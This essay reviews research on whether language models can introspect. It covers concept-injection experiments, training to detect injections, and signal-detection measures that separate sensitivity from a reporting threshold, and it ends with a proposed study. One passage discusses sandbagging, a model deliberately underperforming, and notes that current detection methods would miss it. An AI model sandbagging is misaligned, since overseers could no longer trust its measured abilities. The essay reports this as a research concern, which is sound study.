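| Model | Untrained | Trained on noise, varying layers | Trained on concepts, one layer | Trained on concepts, varying layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% | 14.9% | 28.2% | 60.6% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% | 14.4% | 22.0% | 34.7% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% | 16.8% | 22.7% | 28.3% |

The smallest model gained the most, the opposite of what we would expect if small models lacked the capacity. But this comparison may understate the larger models' gains. The paper lists training layers only up to the sixteenth, which is the last layer of the 1B model but halfway through the 8B model. If the researchers used the same list for all three models, the larger models' averages include many layers that were not used in training.

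The skill generalized little beyond the training examples. Training on injections at one layer helped much less than training on injections at many, and learning to detect noise hardly helped the model detect concepts. The untrained 1B model reached only 15.4% even at its best setting, which gives little sign of a hidden ability. Training therefore seems more likely to have given this model a new skill than to have brought out an existing one.

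Hahami and colleagues say that the skill transferred to judging which of two sentences had the stronger injection, a task not included in the training. When training also included naming the concept, the 1B model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, which is only about chance (50%). At the best setting, its accuracy rose from 49.9% to 100%, so something did transfer, but the model may have just learned to pick whichever sentence stands out more.

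They conclude that even 1B models contain the "representational substrate for introspection". But an injection changes the activations of any model, and Rubin and colleagues used probes to show that a model can hold information about an injection before it can report it.

### One vector added to Gemma

A smaller change gives the best evidence of prior ability. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues trained a single vector b, which they added at one layer of Gemma3-27B on every trial:

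new output = old output + b

Training adjusted only the few thousand numbers in b. It used 8,000 trials with 400 concepts, and taught the model to name the concept on injected trials and deny an injection on the others. On 100 new concepts, the trained vector raised detection by 74.7 percentage points, and detection with correct naming by 54.7, without false positives. Because detection can't exceed 100%, the untrained rate in this comparison must have been about 25% or less. That is below the 38% that Gemma reached at its best setting on all 500 concepts, from which the gain could be at most 62 points.

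The vector b is the same with and without an injection, so the difference between "yes" and "no" must come from the original network. Macar and colleagues therefore think b mainly amplifies an ability that Gemma already had. Adding b also improved detection when they injected the concept at a later layer than b.

Adding a constant can still make a network do something it did not do before. For example, a unit might output zero for any negative input and otherwise pass its input on. If its input is −5 normally and −3 after an injection, its output is zero both times. Adding 4 changes the inputs to −1 and 1, and the outputs to 0 and 1. The injection changes the unit's input with or without the constant, but changes its output only with it. We could call this a hidden ability if having the information is enough, but not if the model must already have been able to use it.

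There is some evidence that the vector changes how Gemma reaches its answer. It pushes Gemma towards "yes" and suppresses the main gate feature that normally promotes "no". Features in later layers then matter more to the answer. A lower threshold for reporting would explain much of this, and the lack of false positives shows that Gemma could distinguish trials with injections from those without them well once its threshold changed. But Gemma could already detect some injections, so the result does not establish that models with no measurable ability have a hidden one.

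### Other questions about the model's own processing

If the vector had improved introspection in general, it should also have helped Gemma with related tasks. Macar and colleagues tested several:

- **Recognising prefilled text.** Gemma correctly disowned 36.3% of the replies that someone else had written for it. With the vector, it disowned only 16.1%.
- **Admitting what influenced an answer.** The researchers gave Gemma hints that changed its answers to exam questions and checked whether its written reasoning mentioned them. With the vector, this fell from 37.5% to 21.5% on one set of questions and from 44.6% to 19.4% on another.
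- **Spotting invented facts.** Accuracy hardly changed on two tasks and fell by three points on a third.

The vector also made Gemma's answers in the first two tests about half as long. Macar and colleagues blame the short, confident answers used in training, which may have made the model more assertive and less likely to explain its answers. So the losses don't show that better detection harms other kinds of self-knowledge, but the training did not improve introspection in general.

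Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman tested transfer more directly in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*. They trained Gemma3-27B on weak injections of 300 nouns, which stopped before the model replied. Some prompts asked for answers such as "east" and "west" instead of "yes" and "no", so the model could not succeed by always favouring "yes". One version learned only to detect injections, and another also learned to name them. Both versions detected every injection of 50 new nouns without false positives, and the second named the right concept 84.6% of the time.

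Learning to detect injections did not teach the model to name the injected concepts. The version trained only on detection named 2.6% of them, and the untrained model named none. Neither trained version became significantly better at holding a word in mind on request, the task in Lindsey's fourth experiment. Thompson and colleagues also asked whether an injected concept was a living thing, where one might find it and what its opposite was. The trained models did no better than the untrained one, though each question was tested on only six concepts. The version trained to name concepts sometimes gave the name despite instructions not to.

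Thompson and colleagues doubt that this kind of detection has much to do with having a model of one's own mind. Their results fit a narrow detector well but are weaker evidence about what the model could do before this training. Earlier work on Gemma found that detection and naming use largely separate mechanisms, so the model could already have had both abilities, and training one might not improve the other.

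Their experiment also shows a problem with the argument from the amount of training. Adapters of several ranks, some as low as 4, learned to detect injections accurately, but lower-rank adapters generally made the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions during an injection. A small adapter has less capacity to learn a precise skill, so it may learn a shortcut instead. The smallest successful change is therefore not always the best evidence of a hidden ability, and researchers need to check such changes with control questions.

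### Preferences that arise without an injection

People mostly want models to report states that nobody injected. The closest test comes from *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025), which studied preferences in two closed OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The researchers first trained the models on 5,000 choices by 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos, and random weights determined how much he cared about features such as ceiling height. The training data did not include the weights.

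The models were asked how heavily they had weighed each feature, and their answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind their actual choices. After the researchers trained them on correct reports for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

Training on reports also made the models' reports more accurate for preferences that the researchers had not instilled. The researchers asked the models to make choices on behalf of new characters, such as which cereal Jean Valjean would prefer, and worked out the actual weights from those choices. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. Singh and colleagues call the study the most carefully controlled positive result in this field.

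The result for instilled preferences is better evidence of self-knowledge than the result for preexisting ones, because the instilled weights were random and could not be guessed from common sense. A model could work out what Jean Valjean would value in a cereal as any reader of *Les Misérables* could. Training may also have taught the models to use the numerical scale better. Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected, since learning the choices could also have taught them the matching descriptions.

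*Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024), a study of self-prediction, used a control that would help here. Training a second model on GPT-4o's cereal choices could show whether GPT-4o has any information about its preferences that the second model could not infer.

Other work casts doubt on whether training simply gives models access to states they already have. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning produced reports that depended very little on the internal signal they described. The researchers then added training on altered signals, but this failed when the adapter could not change how the model processed the text containing the signal. They conclude that training must change the model where the signal arises, and that pretrained models cannot introspect on signals of this kind. If they are right, a model that reports its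 states correctly after training may have learned to produce states that are easier to report.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) trained models to describe behaviours they had learned. This could be useful for auditing regardless of the mechanism, but the paper leaves open whether the models are introspecting in the strict sense. Hahami and colleagues likewise say it is still an open question whether results from the injection experiments on small Llama models transfer to natural settings, such as noticing faulty reasoning.

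### What success after training rules out

These experiments show that small networks can detect injections. A model with 7 billion parameters can report most of them, and one with 1 billion can often locate them. Training did not add parameters to either model, so a lack of parameters did not cause their earlier failures.

That leaves open whether the untrained models could have done the task with a better prompt or a lower response threshold, because an adapter can supply a missing connection between an internal signal and an answer. A model that had suppressed its reports and one that had never learned to make them could both score 95% after the same training.

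Training that never rewards accurate reports avoids part of this problem. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (*Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, 2026) trained Qwen3 models to choose for characters with random preferences, but did not train them to describe those preferences. Models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all learned to make the right choices, but only the largest began to describe the new preferences accurately. This looks like an effect of capability.

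The researchers then trained the 14-billion-parameter model again, changing only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, and its descriptions became markedly more accurate. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can describe a preference only if the information is stored in early enough layers for its existing mechanisms to put it into words. The 14B model's first failure therefore came at least partly from where training had stored the preferences, not from its size alone.

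## How can lack of capability be told apart from failure caused by training?

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A failed test shows only poor performance. Laubrock met this problem in pilot work for his study of whether models can tell who wrote a text, in which four commercial models judged whether a person or an AI had written short German chat messages. The AI messages came from two of the four, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which recognised at most 7% and 14% of their own messages.

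Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller model, both called almost every message human, so both failed if judged by their answers alone. But Laubrock also asked the models how confident they were, and used these ratings to rank the messages by how likely they were to be AI-written. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings placed the AI message above the human one in 69% to 90% of random pairs, depending on the prompt, so they contained useful information that its answers didn't show. GPT-5.4-mini's ratings were misleading, ranking only 20% to 34% of pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing.

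Laubrock divides such a judgement into two steps, encoding the relevant information in the model's activations and then reading it out into an answer. A small model that denies an injection may have failed at either step, or it may have completed both but applied a strict standard for saying "yes". Researchers can tell these cases apart by changing one factor at a time, but not by asking a single question.

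### What each explanation predicts

The table compares a lack of capacity with three other explanations: learned denial, missing discrimination (the model never learned to use the information in its answer) and an artefact (the test measures something other than introspection).

| Change | No capacity | Learned denial | Missing discrimination | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, same post-training | Tells injected from control trials better | Still says "no" | Little improvement | Score follows how much the injection disturbs the model |
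| Same base model, different post-training | Fails with every recipe | Succeeds if the recipe does not reward denial | Succeeds if the recipe teaches it to answer "yes" only with good reason | Answers to unrelated questions change as much |
| Informative prompt | No improvement | Many more detections, few new false positives | Detections and false positives rise together | Any text that makes the model less sure works as well |
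| Reading intermediate layers | No usable signal where the answer forms | "Yes" rises after an injection, then fades | A probe finds the injection, but "yes" does not rise | The same signal appears for odd text or unrelated questions |
| Light training | Fails, or needs a larger model | Works quickly and carries over to other questions | Works, but mainly on the kind of trial in the training | Works only for vectors made in the same way |

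No single row of the table is enough to tell the two apart. Readings from intermediate layers are especially easy to misinterpret, because a probe placed close to the injection would detect it in almost any model. The useful measurement is later, at the position where the model forms its answer, but even there a probe may detect information that the model cannot use.

Light training has a different weakness, which is that even correctly labelled examples can teach a model to rely on a feature that misleads it on other kinds of text. Laubrock found this when he added 2,000 correctly labelled authorship judgements of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model's answers improved on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but became worse than chance on chat messages, where they followed the same pattern as a probe trained only on news. A model trained on one kind of injection could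 make the same mistake with other internal states.

The most informative comparison is between versions of a single base model with different post-training, because their size and pre-training are the same. If a small model fails after one post-training recipe and succeeds after another, its size did not cause the failure. This holds only if neither recipe contains examples of injections, since those could teach the task directly.

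Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is a more troubling variant of learned denial. Macar and colleagues note that their methods would not detect it. A sandbagging model would fit most of the predictions for learned denial, except that an informative prompt might not change its answers.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Several predictions in the table depend on whether detections rise alone or together with false positives. The signal detection calculation that gave Gemma's sensitivity has a companion formula for the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when language models decide to act, gives both. With H for the detection rate, F for the false positive rate and z for a rate's position on the standard bell curve:

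d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Sensitivity, d′ ("d-prime"), is different from d, the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits in earlier experiments. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the average evidence on injected trials and on control trials. When c is zero, the model favours neither answer, and a positive value means it is reluctant to say "yes".

The formulas also work in reverse. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) uses them this way for a memory test, to predict how often people say they have seen an item before:

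H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

F = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ converts a position on the bell curve back into a rate. With d′ fixed at 1.8, changing only the threshold gives these rates:

| Threshold c | Detections | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 2.10 | 11.5% | 0.1% |
| 1.50 | 27.4% | 0.8% |
| 1.00 | 46.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.55 | 63.7% | 7.4% |
| 0.00 | 81.6% | 18.4% |

A model could go from detecting 11.5% of injections to 63.7% without getting any better at distinguishing trials with an injection from trials without one. These detection rates are close to Gemma's before and after researchers removed its refusal direction.

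### What the published rates imply

Neither Macar and colleagues nor Kulveit and colleagues report d′ or c for the conditions below, so the last two columns are new calculations from their published rates.

| Model | Detections | False positives | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma base model | about 40% | 42.3% | −0.1 to 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Gemma assistant, strength 2 | 10.8% | 0% | 1.3 to 1.9 | 1.9 to 2.2 |
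| Gemma, refusal removed, strength 2 | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Gemma assistant, strength 4 | 38.2% | 0% | 2.3 to 2.8 | 1.4 to 1.7 |
| Qwen 32B, no document | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 32B, informative document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.2 | 1.3 |
| Llama 70B, informative document | about 73% | 97% | −1.3 | −1.2 |

The Gemma assistant's d′ is given as a range because its false positive rate is zero. The formula would make d′ infinite at that rate, so analysts replace the zero with a small positive number. At strength 2, the assistant's d′ is 1.3 with a replacement of 0.5%, roughly the usual value after 100 control trials, and 1.9 with 0.1%, roughly the usual value after 500.

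Removing refusal therefore raised Gemma's sensitivity by about 0.5 or not at all, while lowering its threshold from about 2 to 0.6, which fits learned denial. The base model's problem is instead its sensitivity, which is about zero, while its threshold is nearly neutral. Gemma's post-training as a whole seems to have raised both.

Singh and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the single vector that Macar and colleagues trained to improve Gemma's reports. They take the result as evidence that self-report "depends heavily on a reporting criterion shaped by post-training".

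In Qwen, the informative document lowered the threshold and raised d′ from about 0.1 to 2.2, so the prompt did more than make the model readier to say "yes". But the rates used to calculate d′ are average probabilities, not counts of answers. The formulas also assume that evidence varies from trial to trial, whereas much of the variation here is between concepts, so a few easily detected concepts could produce most of the increase. Rounding also makes the d′ without the document imprecise. It would be 0.3 if the true rates were 0.15% and 0.35%, but zero if both were 0.25%.

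The choice of scale can change which prompt looks best. In Vogel's original test with "cat", d′ was 0.4 with the question alone, 1.8 with filler text and 2.5 with the document. By this measure the document's content helped, but on the logit scale filler text did slightly better.

Llama 70B's negative d′ cannot result from a bias towards "yes". Laubrock explains that a bias shifts the threshold equally on every trial, so sensitivity below chance means that the evidence for an injection tends to be stronger on trials without one. With the document, Llama was more likely to report an injection when there was none than when there was one. One possible reason is that injections weaken any firm answer, as Sridharan found in several other models. Llama was almost certain of "yes" without an injection, so an injection would have made "no" more likely.

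### When d′ is misleading

As Llama's result suggests, a positive d′ shows that the answers depend on the injection, but not that the model detected it. Control trials contain no injection, so any effect of an injection on the answer counts towards d′, including a drift that would affect every question. To correct for drift, researchers would need to compare this d′ with the d′ for an unrelated question under the same injections. Without an injection, both questions should have the same probability of a "yes" answer.

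Sensitivity and bias are also hard to separate when rates are near 0% or 100%. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether models could tell word pairs they had produced from pairs someone else had supplied. The models recognised almost all of their own pairs, so d′ and c both depended only on how often they wrongly claimed someone else's. The researchers concluded that neither number could distinguish sensitivity from bias. Gemma has the reverse problem, because when false positives stay at zero, every additional detection raises d′ and lowers c by construction.

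Suppose the trained vector raised Gemma's detection rate from 20% to 95% with no observed false positives. If the true false positive rate after training was 0.5%, the trained model's sensitivity (d′) would be 4.2. An untrained model with the same d′ would give a false positive about once in five million control trials. No ordinary experiment could distinguish that rate from one in a thousand, which would imply a lower d′. These data therefore can't show whether the vector changed only the threshold or made Gemma much more sensitive.

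We also cannot tell whether Claude is more sensitive than Gemma or has a different threshold. Opus 4.1 gave no false positives in 100 control trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. It detected and correctly named at least 20% of the injections at the best setting, so its sensitivity (d′) was probably at least 1.0, but it could have been far higher.

Researchers can avoid the floor by changing how often the prompt says injections occur. If the model combines its evidence with this rate correctly, then:

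log odds of an injection = log odds before the evidence + log strength of the evidence

Changing the stated rate from 50% to 20% should lower the log odds by log 4, or about 1.4, without affecting the evidence. Stating a rate of 90% should produce some false positives, which would make d′ easier to measure. When Laubrock varied the stated rate in authorship judgements, base models adjusted their answers too little and most post-trained models adjusted them too much. Changing the stated rate is therefore a convenient way to move the threshold, but researchers would have to measure how far it moves in each model.

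Another option is a forced choice, such as asking which of two sentences has the stronger injection. With two options:

proportion correct = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

The scores that Hahami and colleagues report for three Gemma 4 models (about 85%, 90% and 95%) correspond to a d′ of 1.5, 1.8 and 2.3. A difference in capability explains this increase better than a change in threshold does. But forced choice does not rule out an artefact, because the altered sentence may simply stand out. In *Introspection via localization*, Godet suggested tracing the mechanism by using two sentences and replacing activations one at a time to see which change the choice.

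### The closest existing experiment

Emilio Ferrara's *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* combined more of these controls than earlier studies. Ferrara gave eight open-weight models, with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, ordinary questions from 12 benchmarks and altered the models' activations as they processed the questions. He then asked the models whether their computation had changed and how sure they were. The experiments comprised more than 78,000 measurements in total.

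Ferrara compared each model's answers with those from three kinds of control:

- **Sham runs**, in which he altered nothing, show how often a model reports a change regardless of what happened.
- **Matched disturbances** are random changes adjusted to disrupt the model's later processing as much as the real intervention. Earlier studies usually matched only the size of the added vector, but a random vector of equal size tends to do less damage.
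- **A text-only observer**, an unaltered copy of the model, sees the visible text but not the altered activations.

No model's reports distinguished altered runs from sham runs. In the largest set of trials, a report from an altered run scored higher than one from a sham run in 50.07% of pairs (counting ties as half), where chance is 50%. Because a small experiment can miss a real difference, Ferrara also calculated the largest advantage consistent with the data, which was 0.15 percentage points.

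Ferrara also checked that the test could detect a model that does report such changes. After brief training, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, with directions it had not been trained on. He reports a d′ of 5.15, the value the formula gives when 99.5% and 0.5% replace the perfect rates of 100% and 0%. This is close to the highest score that 200 trials can give, so the model's true sensitivity could be higher.

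Ferrara probed the activations of two models and detected the intervention with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. In later layers, up to the last one before the answer, the probes made no errors on new trials. This is evidence that the models had the information but that it wasn't connected to their answers. The untrained Qwen model may also have had a threshold problem. It gave the same yes-or-no answer on every trial that Ferrara could score, so its answers could not reveal any sensitivity. Its confidence was lower after an intervention and distinguished altered from sham runs in 64.7% of pairs, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.5. But the disturbance could have lowered its confidence in any answer, so this isn't clear evidence of introspection.

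The controls were less complete than the design suggests. Ferrara fully matched the disruption for only one model. For another he made the random disturbance too strong, and for the rest he used random vectors of a standard size. The observer was the weakest of the three he had planned. His interventions and prompts also differed from Lindsey's, so the result doesn't contradict the detections in Gemma. More importantly, he tested finished models that differed in size, pre-training and post-training, so we can't tell which of these caused their failure.

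### Crossing size with post-training

A decisive study would vary size and post-training separately. Researchers could take three base models of different sizes from one family and give each the same short training in holding a conversation. They could then apply six recipes to every model, for 18 models in total. The recipes would combine two ways of learning with three sets of answers about inner states:

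| | Answers deny inner states | Answers do not mention them | Answers affirm them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good answers | Recipe 1 | Recipe 2 | Recipe 3 |
| Contrasting better with worse answers | Recipe 4 | Recipe 5 | Recipe 6 |

Earlier results suggest that contrast affects sensitivity and that the answers about inner states affect the threshold. Macar and colleagues found one sign that the two interact. Models they trained to affirm inner states by imitation alone often began to report injections indiscriminately. As a control, they also trained models on unrelated preference pairs, which would suit recipe 5. Olmo would be a good family for the study because Ai2 publishes the preference data along with the models. The study need not require much training, since Macar and colleagues changed Olmo's discrimination with adapters trained once on 5,000 pairs.

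The trials should include ordinary injections and controls, unrelated questions during injections, and altered prompts like those of Singh and colleagues. Some injections should stop before the question because, as Ferrara points out, an injection that continues may change how the model understands the question and lead it to answer a slightly different one. Scoring only the first word of the decision prevents the model from inferring the injection from its own reply. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) does this and also moves the injection between positions to check that the reports follow it, although it notes that this check doesn't rule out anomaly detection.

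Varying the strength of the injection helps to separate a report about an internal change from a side effect of that change. Ferrara proposes measuring how much each injection alters the model's predictions for the next word, then estimating what remains as this effect approaches zero:

remaining detection = limit of [detection rate − false positive rate] as the effect on output → 0

If detection disappears at that limit, the model may only be responding to damaged output. If some detection remains, visible damage cannot explain it.

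The study would need many more trials than most studies so far have used. Ferrara estimates that 32 questions per condition give a 95% confidence interval about 1.2 d′ units wide, more than twice the possible gain of 0.5 from removing refusal in Gemma. If the interval narrows with the square root of the number of questions, reducing its width to 0.2 would take about 1,200 questions per condition. Reading the probability of "yes" directly would reduce the number of runs needed to measure rare false positives.

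### Comparing the model with an outsider

An outsider who sees only the text can detect an injection no better than chance if the text is the same with and without it. Comparing the model with an outsider becomes important when researchers ask about states that nobody injected, such as a preference or the reason for a choice.

Psychologists have used this control for decades. In one study, Nisbett and Wilson asked participants which word lists had influenced their answers to later questions, and asked outsiders to predict which lists would. The outsiders' predictions closely matched the participants' explanations, but not the lists' actual effects. The participants seem to have used the same common-sense theories as the outsiders. Without the outsiders' predictions, the participants' explanations could have looked like reports of something only they could observe.

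A similar comparison has already weakened one claim that language models can access their own beliefs. Researchers gave models facts that contradicted what they had learned, for example that the capital of France is Rome. They measured whether "Paris" or "Rome" was dominant in the activations and asked the model to predict the result. Singh and colleagues then trained a simple classifier on the initial representations of the two names, before the model had processed them in context. The classifier predicted the dominance of the learned answer at least as well as the models did, with 49% to 50% accuracy against 46% for Llama 3 70B, and 55% to 57% against 48% for Gemma 3 27B. The models' success therefore did not require access to their own beliefs.

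In the decisive study, the score for natural states should be the model's accuracy minus the outsider's. Song and colleagues would give the outsider no more computing power than the model uses. Ferrara would add a stronger model and a trained classifier to the comparison, a harder test than Song and colleagues' definition requires. Researchers should also report both accuracies, because a tie at low accuracy means something different from a tie at high accuracy.

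### Results that would count against each explanation

Researchers should set these criteria before they see the results. Otherwise they could attribute any failure to a lack of capability and any success to elicitation.

If small models fail for lack of capability, their d′ should be near zero with all six recipes, and larger models should do better with the same recipe. If a small model that was not trained on injections reaches a d′ at least 1 above its score on the matched unrelated questions, its size did not prevent it from detecting injections. If d′ rises with model size under every recipe, that would be evidence that training is not the whole explanation.

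The learned-denial explanation assumes that a model can detect injections but doesn't report them. It would lose support if models trained to deny inner states did no better on forced-choice tests, or when the prompt stated a high injection rate, than on the ordinary test. It would also lose support if changing how models answer questions about inner states left their response criterion, c, unchanged.

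If a lack of discrimination is the main problem, contrastive training should raise d′ and imitation should not. This explanation would be wrong if models trained by imitation already had a clearly positive d′ in tests that remove the effect of the threshold, or if contrastive training did not raise it.

A model's apparent detection of an injection is less likely to be an artefact if the injection changes its answers about detection more than its answers to unrelated questions, if detection persists when the injection hardly affects the output, and if it works for vectors made by several methods. The model should also be able to tell altered activations from altered text. Singh and colleagues would still ask for evidence about the mechanism.

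Size and training may also depend on each other. Contrastive training might improve discrimination only in models large enough to learn from it. The study could measure this directly:

interaction = [d′(large, contrast) − d′(large, imitation)] − [d′(small, contrast) − d′(small, imitation)]

A value clearly above zero would mean that larger models gain more from the same training. A small model would then fail partly because it cannot benefit as much from training that works in a larger one, so neither capability nor training alone would explain the failure.

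Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another, and also exchanged their activations at particular words. If the recipes do matter, applying these methods to two of the 18 models with the same base could show whether a recipe changed how the model carries information about an injection or how it turns that information into an answer.

### What only closed laboratories can run

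Outside researchers could run the whole study on open-weight models. But they could not use it to explain the gap between Opus 4 and earlier Claude models, which Lindsey left unexplained, because only Anthropic has the base models and training recipes.

Anthropic could apply Opus 4's post-training to an earlier Claude base model, and the earlier model's post-training to the Opus 4 base model. If the high detection rate appeared in the earlier base model with Opus 4's post-training, post-training would be the better explanation. If it appeared in the Opus 4 base model with the earlier post-training, something in pre-training would be responsible, though not necessarily model size. Post-training may not transfer perfectly between base models, so Anthropic would also need to check that the resulting assistants could hold an ordinary conversation and follow the test instructions.

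Anthropic could also run cheaper tests on its existing models. It could record the probability of "yes" during Lindsey's control questions, check whether older Claude models detect injections without reporting them, and ask Opus 4.1 to distinguish an injection from an altered prompt. Other companies with closed models could do the same, or let outside researchers choose the concepts and trials and score the answers.
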